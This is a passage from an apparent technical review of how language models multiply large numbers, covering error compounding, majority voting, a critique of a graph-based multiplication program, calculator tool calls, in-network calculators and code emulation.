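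To argue that c is small, they also assume that wrong values are spread roughly evenly over the possible ones. Bolton and colleagues found uneven errors in small models that answer directly. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random guessing. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one.

### Are the errors independent?

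The best evidence on whether errors at different steps are independent comes from addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several leading 2025 models sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length, and asked for only the answer. One common error was to carry when a column added up to 9, or to fail to carry when it added up to 10. These errors largely fitted the independent model, with a success rate of (1 − p)^n, where p is here the chance of an error in a column at risk and n is the number of such columns. Most columns had little risk of this error, so counting every step would overstate the chance of failure.

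Another common error, which did not fit this pattern, was that a model sometimes shifted one number by a few places relative to the other, making most of the answer's digits wrong. GPT-5 made this error less often when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because each of its tokens holds three digits. Multiplication also requires lining up shifted rows, so the same kind of error could occur there.

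The step accuracy p may also change during a calculation. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running sum as new words arrived. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models answering without reasoning made more mistakes of their own, so the simple formula overestimates their accuracy. The planted mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on.

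Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the compounding argument from the other side. They point out that a few tokens in a text matter much more than the rest, and propose the formula

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens and the two error rates apply to key and other tokens. If k grows slowly, long texts can stay reliable. Their paper draws together other people's results on language in general and has no new experiment. Its argument is weaker for multiplication, where every digit of the answer has to be right and the number of digit products grows with n², so k cannot stay small.

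The most important assumption is that the model corrects its own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted wrong carries and digits in training examples of four-digit multiplication, imitating the mistakes that fine-tuned models make. Training on these examples did not teach the models to correct themselves.

### What later models show

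Reasoning models have nevertheless reached the accuracy that long products require. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply and be right at least 80% of the time. If every step were equally reliable, that implies a step accuracy of about 99.99%. Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and large models made to answer without reasoning could add no more than six.

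In Mohsenvand's comparison, four models got all 20 of their 20-digit products right, which puts a lower bound of 86% on their success rate at that length. Over 800 steps, that corresponds to an accuracy of at least 99.98% per step, counting as correct any errors the model repaired.

The compounding argument can be used to calculate how accurate each step must be for operands of a given length. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes about 20,000 steps, so a 95% success rate allows only about one uncorrected error per 400,000 steps. The argument does not establish a maximum length for all models, nor does it show that a model will succeed beyond the lengths tested.

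### Using the graph in practice

The graph helps a developer choose how much work to put into one step. A step that multiplies two digits and adds a carry from 0 to 8 has 900 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all, but a step that adds nine long numbers at once has too many to try.

Small steps also make it cheaper to catch errors by repetition. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and each call to the model made just one of them. The software repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and the system finished without an error. If each vote is right with probability p and the software waits for a lead of k votes, the accepted answer is right with probability

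1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

This assumes independent votes and a single competing wrong answer. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, an 800-step multiplication would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.03% without voting. Putting several steps into each call makes the method much more expensive, because each added step lowers the chance that the whole reply is right.

Voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves with much higher error rates than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a more general version of the system.

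The graph helps locate the error when a product is wrong. A checker recalculates each value in order from the inputs the model wrote. Suppose the working for 29 × 43 contains 387, 760 and the answer 1,147. The final addition is correct, but the row for 20 × 43 should be 860, not 760. The developer can redo that row and the addition and keep the rest. Comparing only the final answers would reveal an error in the hundreds digit but not the step that caused it. The same check also catches errors in the working when the final answer is correct.

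Finally, the arrows show how long each value has to be kept. In the running example, the carry 2 from 27 is used only to compute 38, so the model can discard it after that step. The row 387 has to be kept until the final addition. For 20-digit operands, keeping every row until the end means storing about 400 digits. Adding each row to a running total as soon as it is finished reduces this to one total of at most 40 digits, besides the operands, the current carry and the position reached. Each step needs only a few of these values. In Sketchpad, a multiplication step reads two digits and a carry, and an addition step reads a carry, a digit of the row and a digit of the running total, while the runtime stores everything else.

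## The graph-based algorithm of Tuncer and colleagues

In *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system*, Tuncer, Dogan and colleagues (2023) proposed a program as a solution to ChatGPT's multiplication errors. They report 100% accuracy and describe their work as "effectively solving the multiplication challenge of GPT-based and other large language models". The program does ordinary long multiplication in Matlab and Python, without using a language model. The method is correct, but its score does not measure whether a model's arithmetic improved.

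### The diagram and the ×10^k operator

Dziri and colleagues drew the computation graph in *Faith and Fate* to describe long multiplication, so that they could compare a model's working with it. They did not find the graph inside GPT-4, so adding a node to it does not change the model. Tuncer and colleagues started from this graph and took it to be the method GPT itself uses. Their first diagram, titled "GPT multiplication algorithm", shows 8 × 79 = 632 worked out from the digit products 8 × 7 and 8 × 9.

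The second diagram shows the proposed method on 29 × 43. The method multiplies 29 by 3 at "level 0" and by 4 at "level k", with the usual carries, to get 87 and 116. A new operator, ×10^k, turns 116 into 1,160, which is added to 87 to get 1,247. Tuncer and colleagues credit this operator with the method's success.

The operator is the shift taught in school for starting the second row of a long multiplication. The diagram for 8 × 79 and Dziri and colleagues' diagram for 7 × 49 have no shift because a one-digit multiplier produces only one row. Dziri and colleagues did include the shift for longer multipliers. The Python program in their appendix multiplies each row by its power of ten, and their worked example for 35 × 90 turns 315 into 3,150.

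Tuncer and colleagues define k as the highest power of ten in the larger operand, which is 1 for 43. This definition is enough only for two-digit operands. For two three-digit numbers, k would be 2, but the three rows must be multiplied by 1, 10 and 100. Their code correctly multiplies each row by its own power of ten.

### The procedure on 29 × 43

The program stores each operand as a list of digits, here a = [2, 9] and b = [4, 3]. It also builds a 10 × 10 table of digit products, so it can look up 9 × 3 = 27 instead of calculating it. It then multiplies each digit of a by every digit of b, working from right to left in both. At each step it adds the carry to the product from the table, stores the last digit of the total and keeps the rest as the next carry.

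| Digit of a | Digit of b | Product from table | Carry in | Total | Digit stored | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 0 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 | 2 | 38 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The stored digits go into a matrix with one row for each digit of a. Each row has one cell for each digit of b, plus one on the left for the final carry. The carry always fits in one cell because the largest possible total is 9 × 9 + 8 = 89, and the carry never exceeds 8. In this example the rows are 3 8 7 and 0 8 6.

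The program then converts each row to an ordinary number, shifts it and adds, which gives 387 + 86 × 10 = 1,247. The diagram has different rows, 87 and 116, because it multiplies 29 by the digits of 43. The code produces those rows only when a is 43 and b is 29.

The method gives the correct product for operands of any length. At every step, the total equals the stored digit plus ten times the carry, so each finished row equals b multiplied by one digit of a. Adding the shifted rows gives the product. For example, 29 × 43 = 9 × 43 + 10 × (2 × 43).

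### Errors in the listings

Tuncer and colleagues give the procedure as steps in the main text, as pseudocode, in Matlab and in Python. These four versions don't agree, and someone who copies the wrong one will get wrong products.

In the pseudocode and the Python listing, the inner loop looks up the product of a[i] and b[i] instead of a[i] and b[j]. Because i stays fixed within each row, the program uses the same digit of b for the whole row. For 29 × 43, it multiplies 9 by 3 twice and 2 by 4 twice, which gives rows of 297 and 88 and an answer of 1,177 instead of 1,247. If a has more digits than b, the first lookup in the Python version is for a digit of b that doesn't exist, and the program stops with an error. The Matlab listing uses the correct index.

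The Python code that builds the lookup table has a similar fault. Both loops begin with "for i", so j never receives a value and the program stops before it multiplies anything. The letters i and j are easy to confuse in print, so these may be typesetting errors. The reported results must have come from different code, since the Python listing could not have scored 100%.

Another error is in step 4 of the main text, which multiplies the final carry of each row by a power of ten that is one too low. In the row for 9 × 43, the 3 belongs in the hundreds place but is put in the tens place, so 387 becomes 87 + 30 = 117 and the answer becomes 977. The pseudocode, Matlab code and Python code all use the correct power.

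Running 29 × 43 exposes all of these errors, but 29 × 44 would not reveal the faulty index because both digits of b are 4.

The listings also have a length limit that is not part of the method. Matlab's default numbers have the same limit as JavaScript's, 2^53 or about 9.007 × 10^15. Just above that limit, they can hold only even integers. The square of 99,999,999 falls in this range and is odd, so the Matlab listing must get it wrong. The Python listing uses the fixed-size integers of NumPy, a numerical library. These normally go up to about 9.2 × 10^18, and many products of two ten-digit numbers are larger. Python's own integers have no such limit, so a developer can fix this by using them instead of NumPy's.

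### What the evaluation measured

Tuncer and colleagues ran their program on 200,000 problems for each of six combinations of operand length: 3 by 3, 4 by 4, 5 by 5, 3 by 4, 3 by 5 and 4 by 5 digits. The program got every product right. They give the total correctly as 1,200,000 problems in the text, but as 1,000,000 in the abstract.

For comparison, Tuncer and colleagues took GPT-4's accuracy from Dziri and colleagues for the three sizes with operands of equal length. They give no GPT-4 accuracy for the other three sizes, but they show one GPT-4 answer for each of the six, all of them wrong.

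| Problem | True product | GPT-4's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 689 × 997 | 686,933 | 687,213 | 0.04% |
| 9,247 × 9,019 | 83,398,693 | 83,395,093 | 0.004% |
| 10,231 × 48,199 | 493,123,969 | 493,301,869 | 0.04% |
| 987 × 8,765 | 8,651,055 | 8,653,755 | 0.03% |
| 761 × 98,414 | 74,893,054 | 75,000,254 | 0.14% |
| 3,812 × 18,520 | 70,598,240 | 70,649,440 | 0.07% |

One example per size is too few to establish an error rate, and the first is atypical, since GPT-4 got most three-digit products right. The answers show the familiar pattern of errors in the middle digits. All six have the right number of digits and the right last digit, and five have the last two digits right.

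Tuncer and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on a single product of eight-digit numbers, 99,410,597 × 89,687,949. All three got it wrong. GPT-4 was off by less than 0.01% and GPT-3.5 by about 0.1%, but Bard's answer was 15% too low and ended in 2, which is impossible for the product of two odd numbers. The program gave the correct product, about 8.916 × 10^15, which is only just small enough for Matlab's default number format to store exactly.

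A correct multiplication program always scores 100%, so the 1,200,000 problems test only whether the programmers made a mistake. By the rule of thumb for perfect scores, the program's error rate is at most about 2.5 in a million for that mix of sizes. The short proof above is stronger evidence because it covers every length. At these sizes, the built-in `*` operator in Matlab and Python gives the same exact products without a graph.

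The comparison is therefore between a calculator and a language model without one. The lookup table supplies every digit product, and conventional code does every carry, shift and sum. In Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, which also follows long multiplication, the network produces the digits and carries itself, so a correct answer is evidence about the network's own ability. Tuncer and colleagues did not modify GPT-4, and they call integration with ChatGPT "a logical next step".

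### How a model could use the procedure

An explicit list of small steps remains useful, and a developer could give it to a model as a tool, a prompt or training data. Each use needs to be tested separately.

If the program were used as a tool, the model would send it the operands and receive the product. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, report that handing simple calculations to outside software in this way often gave 100% success. A developer could test whether the graph contributes anything by running one model on the same problems with no tool, with this program, and with an ordinary multiplication command. The two tools should do equally well, because both are exact and any errors would come from the model calling them incorrectly or miscopying numbers.

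The procedure breaks the rows into digit-sized steps but adds all of them in one line. This is a weakness in a prompt because Matlab can do that addition reliably, but a model may not. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B followed a long-multiplication layout for 62 × 79. It wrote both rows correctly, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. A prompt based on this algorithm should also spell out the addition column by column, with a subtotal after each row.

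Dziri and colleagues had already given GPT-4 much the same steps in a prompt. They wrote several versions, from wordy to terse, but GPT-4 did not stay accurate on the largest problems even with the best one.

A test on current models would use a few hundred random problems per length and the same token budget with and without the steps. It would score each row and each subtotal as well as the answer. The strongest models of late 2026 leave no room for improvement at 20 digits, so the test would need models that still fail there. Several of the open-weight models in Mohsenvand's comparison are good candidates because they failed mostly by running out of tokens, and a compact layout might let them finish.

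The program could generate any number of correct worked examples for training by printing every intermediate value. Ben Slama and Armetta trained Llama 3.2 3B on such examples of multiplying a four- to six-digit number by a single digit, which is one row of the algorithm. They first trained the model on each operation separately, and it got at least 99% of each right. At that accuracy, with one operation of each kind per digit, about 90% of its rows would have been correct. It got 42.1% of them right, compared with 13.5% for the same model without that first stage of training.

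The model had learned the operations but often failed to carry out a whole row of them. An experiment with the full algorithm would need to add the shifts and the column-by-column addition, and compare the trained model with the same model trained only on questions and answers. It should also test length generalisation.

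## Sending the calculation to an interpreter or calculator

Tuncer and colleagues wrote an exact multiplier but did not connect it to a language model. Developers make that connection with a tool call, in which the model writes a request and conventional software returns the answer. This is the simplest reliable way to get correct products from a model. The interpreter does not make arithmetic mistakes, so almost all errors occur before or after the calculation.

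### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 73,904,618 × 52,081,397. The developer has already put a short description of the calculator in the prompt, giving its name and the input it accepts.

The model first has to start a tool call instead of writing an answer. Ordinary next-token prediction determines which it does, so a model that assigns a high enough probability to answering immediately will do so unless the developer's settings force a call.

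The model then writes the expression, 73904618 * 52081397, as the calculator's input or as a line in a short program. It copies the 16 digits from the user's message without the commas, which Python would read as separators between numbers.

The runtime detects the finished request, pauses the model and passes the expression to the interpreter, which returns 3849055750191346. A calculator that uses JavaScript's ordinary numbers would also give this product exactly, but it could round a longer one.

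Finally, the runtime adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model then copies the 16-digit product into its reply.

A copying error is as harmful as an arithmetic error. If the model swaps two digits and sends 73940618, the interpreter correctly returns 3,850,930,680,483,346. This is 0.05% above the answer to the user's question, but it has the correct number of digits and the correct last three digits.

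The model has far fewer chances to make such an error than in written long multiplication, though. For two n-digit operands, it copies about 4n digits, while long multiplication takes about 2n² steps. Suppose each copied digit and each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. At 20 digits, copying succeeds 99.2% of the time and long multiplication 92%. At 100 digits, the figures are 96% and 14%.

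### From program-aided models to reinforcement learning

Two papers from 2022 popularized this division of labour. In *PAL: Program-aided Language Models*, Luyu Gao and colleagues had a model write its solution to a word problem as a program, which an interpreter then ran. Wenhu Chen and colleagues proposed much the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Gao's group also built GSM-Hard, a test that puts large numbers into school word problems. In a later variant, Chain of Code, the model predicts the output of lines that the interpreter cannot run. The next section covers this kind of prediction.

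Commercial assistants soon included the method. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained its GPT models to use a built-in Code Interpreter, alternating between code and text until they reach an answer.

In 2025, several groups used reinforcement learning to train models to call interpreters. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. ReTool and ToRL, two of these systems, let the model run code in the middle of its reasoning and reward it for a correct final answer, so nobody has to mark where a call belongs. But this reward does little to encourage calls on problems the model usually gets right without them, so occasional errors on those problems may remain after training. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) applies reinforcement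 learning to calculator use in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target.

### Missed calls and misused results

Models often fail to call a tool that would have given them the right product. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, got 37% of products right without an interpreter and 84% when it was free to use one. When they added the sentence "Use code to answer the following question", it got 100%. GPT-4o correctly worked out short products in text and used code for very long ones. Its errors came at the lengths in between, where it still answered in text but not reliably. The weaker GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 got every product right because they switched to code at shorter lengths.

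If a model calls the tool on a share c of problems, and gets a share t of those and a share u of the others right, its overall accuracy is

P(correct) = c × t + (1 − c) × u

With c = 0.95, t = 0.999 and u = 0.6, this gives 97.9% accuracy. Of the 21 errors per thousand problems, 20 come from missed calls, so a better calculator would hardly help.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for open models that could choose whether to use a calculator. One test asked for the product of two to seven numbers, each with one to four digits, and the other asked for the square of a number with 4 to 40 digits. Each test had 1,000 problems, and replies could not exceed 512 tokens.

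| Model | Products: called | Products: correct | Squares: called | Squares: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 11% | 29% | 56% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are rounded, so a score of 100% could include a few errors per thousand.

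Mistral Small 3.1 often failed to call the calculator and also misused it. When the researchers made it call the calculator for every square, it corrected 656 of its 1,000 unaided answers. When it could choose, it didn't make the call for 305 of those 656. A note in the paper's appendix gives the number corrected as 1, but only 656 fits the 35% score. Almost none of the unaided answers were right, so about a third of the forced calls still ended in a wrong answer.

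Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator every time and got no answers right. On the first test, using the calculator turned 166 correct answers into wrong ones. Qwen3-30B-IT also called the calculator for every square, yet 5% of its answers were wrong. These errors must come from the request to the calculator or the use of its result, but the scores do not show which. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) includes both badly formed input and disregard of a valid result among its ten types of failure on mathematical problems.

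Newer commercial models also misjudge when to call a tool. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 skipped many tool calls that would have helped on GSM-Hard. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tests voice models with general tools, GPT-Realtime-1.5 made the right decision in 85.2% of cases that needed a tool and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live in 74.1%. Both models were right less often when no tool was needed.

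Needless calls matter less for multiplication, because running a calculator takes very little computing power. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether the model needed the tool. When this classifier decided for gpt-oss-120b on the first test, calls fell from 61% to 4% of problems, but accuracy also fell, from 100% to 91%. Requiring a call every time is safer for someone who needs correct products, provided they have first checked that the model can use the result.

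The runtime can catch most copying errors with string comparisons. Before running the call, it checks that both operands appear in the user's message or in an earlier tool result. Afterwards, it checks that the reply contains the returned number digit for digit. The runtime can also insert the number into the reply, so the model never has to copy it.

### Calculators inside the network

Some researchers have built the calculator into the network so that the model does not have to write a request. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) adds a module called the Integrated Gated Calculator to Llama 3.1 8B. Dietz and Klakow inserted the module after layer 1 and trained only its 17 million weights, keeping the model's original 8 billion fixed.

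For the question "What is 29 times 43?", the module works as follows.

1. It waits for the token that marks the end of the user's turn, which Dietz and Klakow call the anchor token. By then the whole problem is in the text.
2. An attention mechanism uses the anchor token to find the tokens that describe the calculation. From their internal lists of numbers, a trained component estimates the operation and every digit of both operands.
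3. The calculator takes the most probable digit at each position, which should give 29 and 43, and the most probable operation. Fixed code then computes 1,247 on the graphics processor that runs the model.
4. A second trained component feeds the digits of 1,247 back into the network at each later token. The remaining layers turn them into text.

In the last step, the module computes a gate weight for each token of the reply, which controls how strongly the calculator's result changes the network's internal state. A weight near zero leaves that state nearly unchanged. The calculator runs once for every question, so the model doesn't need to decide whether to call it, and the gate suppresses the result when the question doesn't involve arithmetic. Dietz and Klakow report that this worked on non-arithmetic tasks, but these had easily recognisable wording.

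The digits start from the left and placeholders fill the remaining positions, so 29 becomes 2, 9 and then only placeholders. Llama 3.1 groups digits into tokens of three from the left, so with this alignment the first digit of a number always comes from the same place in its first token. Training often failed with the more obvious alignment from the right.

The usual training signal cannot pass back through the discrete choice of a single digit at each position, so Dietz and Klakow labelled each training problem with its operands and operation and trained the reading component directly on those labels. Training took two to four days on one graphics processor with 10,000 examples.

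They tested the module on BIG-bench Arithmetic, which has numbers of up to five digits. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the same data with an adapter of equal size but no calculator.

| Operation | Adapter without calculator | Integrated Gated Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

The calculator is conventional code that training never changes, and it does all the arithmetic, although Dietz and Klakow describe the model as solving multiplication without external tools. The 99% measures how well the trained components read the operands and pass on the result. In Wu and colleagues' test, several ordinary models scored above 99% with an external calculator. Developers must also set the module's maximum number length before training. The published version calculates with up to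 10 digits, just enough for the product of two five-digit numbers.

An earlier system, *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024), attaches a small symbolic module to Llama 3 models, again without changing their weights. It does not read the operands from the network or use the network to write the result. At each token, one trained component uses the model's internal state to choose among ten operations, such as multiplication or square root, and an ordinary text parser supplies the most recent numbers in the text. A second trained component, the switch, produces a number between 0 and 1. If that number is above 0.5, the system outputs the module's result as the next piece of text, and otherwise it outputs the model's own token.

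The system made no errors on 9,000 problems, including 1,000 products of seven-digit numbers. GPT-4o got none of the products right without tools and 99% of them right with its code interpreter. The parser and the module handle the digits, so the network only has to choose the right operation at the right moment.

The switch did not always work correctly in longer texts. On two sets of word problems, it sometimes triggered on expressions unlike those in its training data. The basic version performs one operation at a time, so it cannot evaluate 3 + 5 + 7. Llama also sometimes added extra digits to a correct result, which could turn 1247 into 12475. Dugan and colleagues prevented this by adding blank lines and a full stop after every computed number.

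*How Would You Do Math If You Only Had Matrices?* describes the Rune project, which went further in reading the calculation from inside a model. Its software recovered the operation and both operands from Llama's internal state, without access to the prompt's text, and passed them to Python. It substantially raised accuracy on four operations, including multiplication, and did not trigger on any of 10,200 examples that called for no calculation, such as quoted arithmetic. Writing the result back into the network was no more accurate than correcting the output tokens, and it disturbed the surrounding text more. The method also failed to transfer to a Qwen model. Developers using it would probably have to repeat the work for each model, whereas a text-based calculator works with any model that can write a valid request.

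### Errors outside the arithmetic

Suppose an invoice lists 29 boxes at €43 each with a 10% discount. A model that sends only 29 * 43 to the calculator gets 1,247, but the customer owes €1,122.30, and the calculator cannot detect that the discount is missing.

GSM-Hard shows how large this part of the problem can be. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 78% of its word problems with no tool, 79% with its interpreter and 83% with the best coding prompt. On plain multiplication problems, code raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to as much as 100%. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b with a calculator solved 100% of Wu and colleagues' multiplication problems but only 65% of GSM-Hard.

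*Learning to Use Tools* separates calculation errors from planning errors in a model before it was given a calculator. Calculation errors, the only kind a calculator can remove, were frequent in Countdown problems with three numbers and with four. Planning errors, in which the model combined the numbers in a way that could not reach the target, were much more common with four numbers than with three.

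Any exact multiplier used in conversation needs the right operands from the text. This includes Sketchpad, whose dialogue results appear below. Developers should therefore test complete questions as well as bare products, and record the expression the model sent so they can tell whether a wrong answer came from the request or the reply.

### When to use a tool and when not to

When the task is only to multiply two numbers, an external calculator is usually the best choice. In Mohsenvand's comparison, gpt-oss-120b without tools got 3 of 20 products of 20-digit numbers right, with up to 32,768 tokens per reply. With a calculator and at most 512 tokens, it got 99% of Wu and colleagues' squares right. The numbers squared averaged 22 digits, so the two tasks are close in size, though not identical.

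The tool is also faster. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports that reasoning models use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. In Dugan and colleagues' arithmetic tests, GPT-4o with its interpreter used about 54 on average. Running the code and restarting the model adds a delay, but it is short compared with the time needed to generate thousands of extra tokens.

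A model may have no tool available, for example because it runs on a device without an interpreter or because an operator forbids it to execute code. Dugan and colleagues warn that running whatever code a model writes can make a system less secure. A tool that accepts only two whole numbers and returns their product avoids most of that risk.

The other reason to do without a tool is to test what the model can do alone. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures a model's zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. With a calculator, the horizon for multiplication could be infinite, and it would no longer measure the network's own arithmetic. That arithmetic can still matter in a system with tools, because the model may work out a small product without calling one. Someone certifying such a system has to test the model with the tool off as well, unless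 the runtime forces a call for every product.

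## Having the model emulate a program

In code emulation, a language model predicts what a program would do, without using an interpreter to run it. The program may come from the user or the model.

### A multiplication loop for 29 × 43

This Python program multiplies 29 by the digits of 43, one at a time from the right:

```
a, b, total, shift = 29, 43, 0, 1
while b > 0:
    d = b % 10
    p = a * d
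    total = total + p * shift
    b = b // 10
    shift = shift * 10
```

The expression `b % 10` gives the last digit of b, and `b // 10` removes that digit. The variable `shift` holds the power of ten for the current row. To emulate the program, a model has to predict the program's state (the value of every variable) after each line. At the end of each pass, it also has to go back to the test `b > 0` and predict whether the loop continues.

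| Line | d | p | total | b | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 43 | 1 |
| `d = b % 10` | 3 | – | 0 | 43 | 1 |
| `p = a * d` | 3 | 87 | 0 | 43 | 1 |
| `total = total + p * shift` | 3 | 87 | 87 | 43 | 1 |
| `b = b // 10` | 3 | 87 | 87 | 4 | 1 |
| `shift = shift * 10` | 3 | 87 | 87 | 4 | 10 |
| `d = b % 10` | 4 | 87 | 87 | 4 | 10 |
| `p = a * d` | 4 | 116 | 87 | 4 | 10 |
| `total = total + p * shift` | 4 | 116 | 1247 | 4 | 10 |
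| `b = b // 10` | 4 | 116 | 1247 | 0 | 10 |
| `shift = shift * 10` | 4 | 116 | 1247 | 0 | 100 |

The value of a stays at 29 throughout. After the first pass, b is 4, so the loop continues. After the second pass, b is 0, so the loop ends with a total of 1,247.

The amount of arithmetic in each line depends on the program. Emulating `print(29 * 43)` is no easier than answering directly, because the line contains the whole multiplication. A loop that adds 29 to a total 43 times has only easy steps, but with a 20-digit multiplier it would need at least 10^19 passes. The loop above needs one pass per digit of `b`. But when `a` has 20 digits, the line `p = a * d` contains 20 single-digit multiplications and their carries, and splitting it into single-digit steps takes a second loop inside the first.

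A full trace is also long. For two 20-digit numbers, writing out all six variables after every line of this loop takes about 9,000 digits, while the rows and subtotals of ordinary long multiplication take about 1,200.

### The 2021 scratchpad work

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced the scratchpad, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. They first tested it on addition, with training text that showed the digit and carry for each column of a sum such as 29 + 57. They fine-tuned models of up to a billion weights on numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models that answered directly failed completely on the longer sums, while models with a scratchpad did better the larger they were. Training a model with a scratchpad and then retraining it to answer directly brought no significant benefit, so the gain seems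 to come from writing the steps when answering, not just from the extra information in the training examples.

They then applied the same idea to Python programs, using a model with about 137 billion weights. The model had to write each line as the program would reach it, followed by the values of all local variables, much as in the table above. On 200 short artificial programs with small numbers, the fine-tuned model predicted 41.5% of results correctly with a trace and 20% without one. Without fine-tuning, and with only three examples in the prompt, the model got 26.5% with a trace and 11% without. The researchers changed the scoring rule to get the 26.5%. Under the original rule, the model would have scored about zero because it never copied its final value into the variable that the rule checked.

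On programs written by people, the trace helped only after much more training. After training on 374 tasks, the model solved 5.1% of test tasks with a trace and 10.3% without one. After training on traces of about 17,000 more programs, hundreds of thousands of traces from a programming site and millions of single-line examples, it solved 26.6%. A task counted as solved only if the model gave the right output for all three test inputs. When each input was counted separately, 46.0% of outputs were right but 41.9% of traces were, so in at least 4% of cases the model reached the right output through a faulty trace.

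These figures cover only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose traces fit into 512 tokens. A trace of the loop above for two 20-digit numbers would have been many times over that limit. Current models can write far longer traces, but writing the state after every line still takes many tokens.

### Chain of Code

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, combined emulation with a real interpreter. Their aim was to use code on questions that code alone cannot answer, such as how many remarks in a text are sarcastic. The method has two stages. First the model writes a program, which may call functions that don't exist. Then the runtime goes through the program line by line:

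1. It gives the line to Python. If Python can run it, Python updates the program's state.
2. If Python reports an error, the runtime gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the history of the state, and the model predicts the new state.
3. The runtime passes that state back to Python and continues with the next line. At the end, it reads the result from a variable called `answer`.

In the researchers' example, the program sets `answer` to 0, adds the result of `is_sarcastic('you don't say')` and then adds 1. Python runs the first line but fails on the second because `is_sarcastic` is undefined, so the model predicts that `answer` is now 1. Python then runs the third line and gets 2.

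Li and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. With three worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, averaged 84%, compared with 72% using an ordinary chain of thought. The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed.

| Method | All tasks | Algorithmic tasks | Multi-step arithmetic |
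|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55% | 41% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 72% | 71% | 48% |
| Chain of Code, line by line | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| Python only | 48% | 80% | 100% |
| Model only, with a state trace | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Model only, final answer | 57% | 50% | 1% |

The arithmetic column shows that Python, rather than the model, does the calculating. Its problems look like ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)), and every variant that used Python solved all of them. Without Python, the model solved almost none by emulating its own code, although it solved 48% by reasoning in ordinary text. Emulation probably failed because the program held the whole expression in one line, so a state trace would add no intermediate results.

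An ordinary multiplication such as `29 * 43` is valid Python, so in this system the interpreter runs it and the model never has to emulate it. The 84% result shows that splitting work between an interpreter and a model helps on a mixed set of tasks, but it isn't evidence that the model can multiply exactly.

The model can still end up doing the multiplication if a line combines it with a step Python can't run. If the program contains `total = 29 * get_price("box")` and `get_price` doesn't exist, Python fails on the whole line, and the model has to predict both the price and the total. If the price is assigned on its own line, the model predicts only the price and Python does the multiplication.

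Li and colleagues' full results show that keeping a state trace had uneven effects on model-only accuracy, although they write that it improved the results on every task. The trace raised accuracy from 24% to 71% on a task about tracking objects that people swap, but lowered it from 44% to 13% on one about recognising geometric shapes. Among calculation tasks, the benefit was clearest on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, where accuracy rose from 22% to 45%. Python alone reached 71% on GSM8K, and adding the model's emulation did not raise this.

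### Following the code or recognising it

A model can also give a program's correct output without following the program's steps. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B, none of which had access to an interpreter.

The simplest programs were straight-line code, in which each line adds, subtracts or copies a variable and there are no loops. The researchers varied the length from 10 to 50 lines and asked the models for the final value of one variable. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were fairly reliable, GPT-3.5-Turbo was less so, and the other three often failed even on short programs. Most errors, including more than 95% of GPT-4's, came in replies that gave a final value without a trace.

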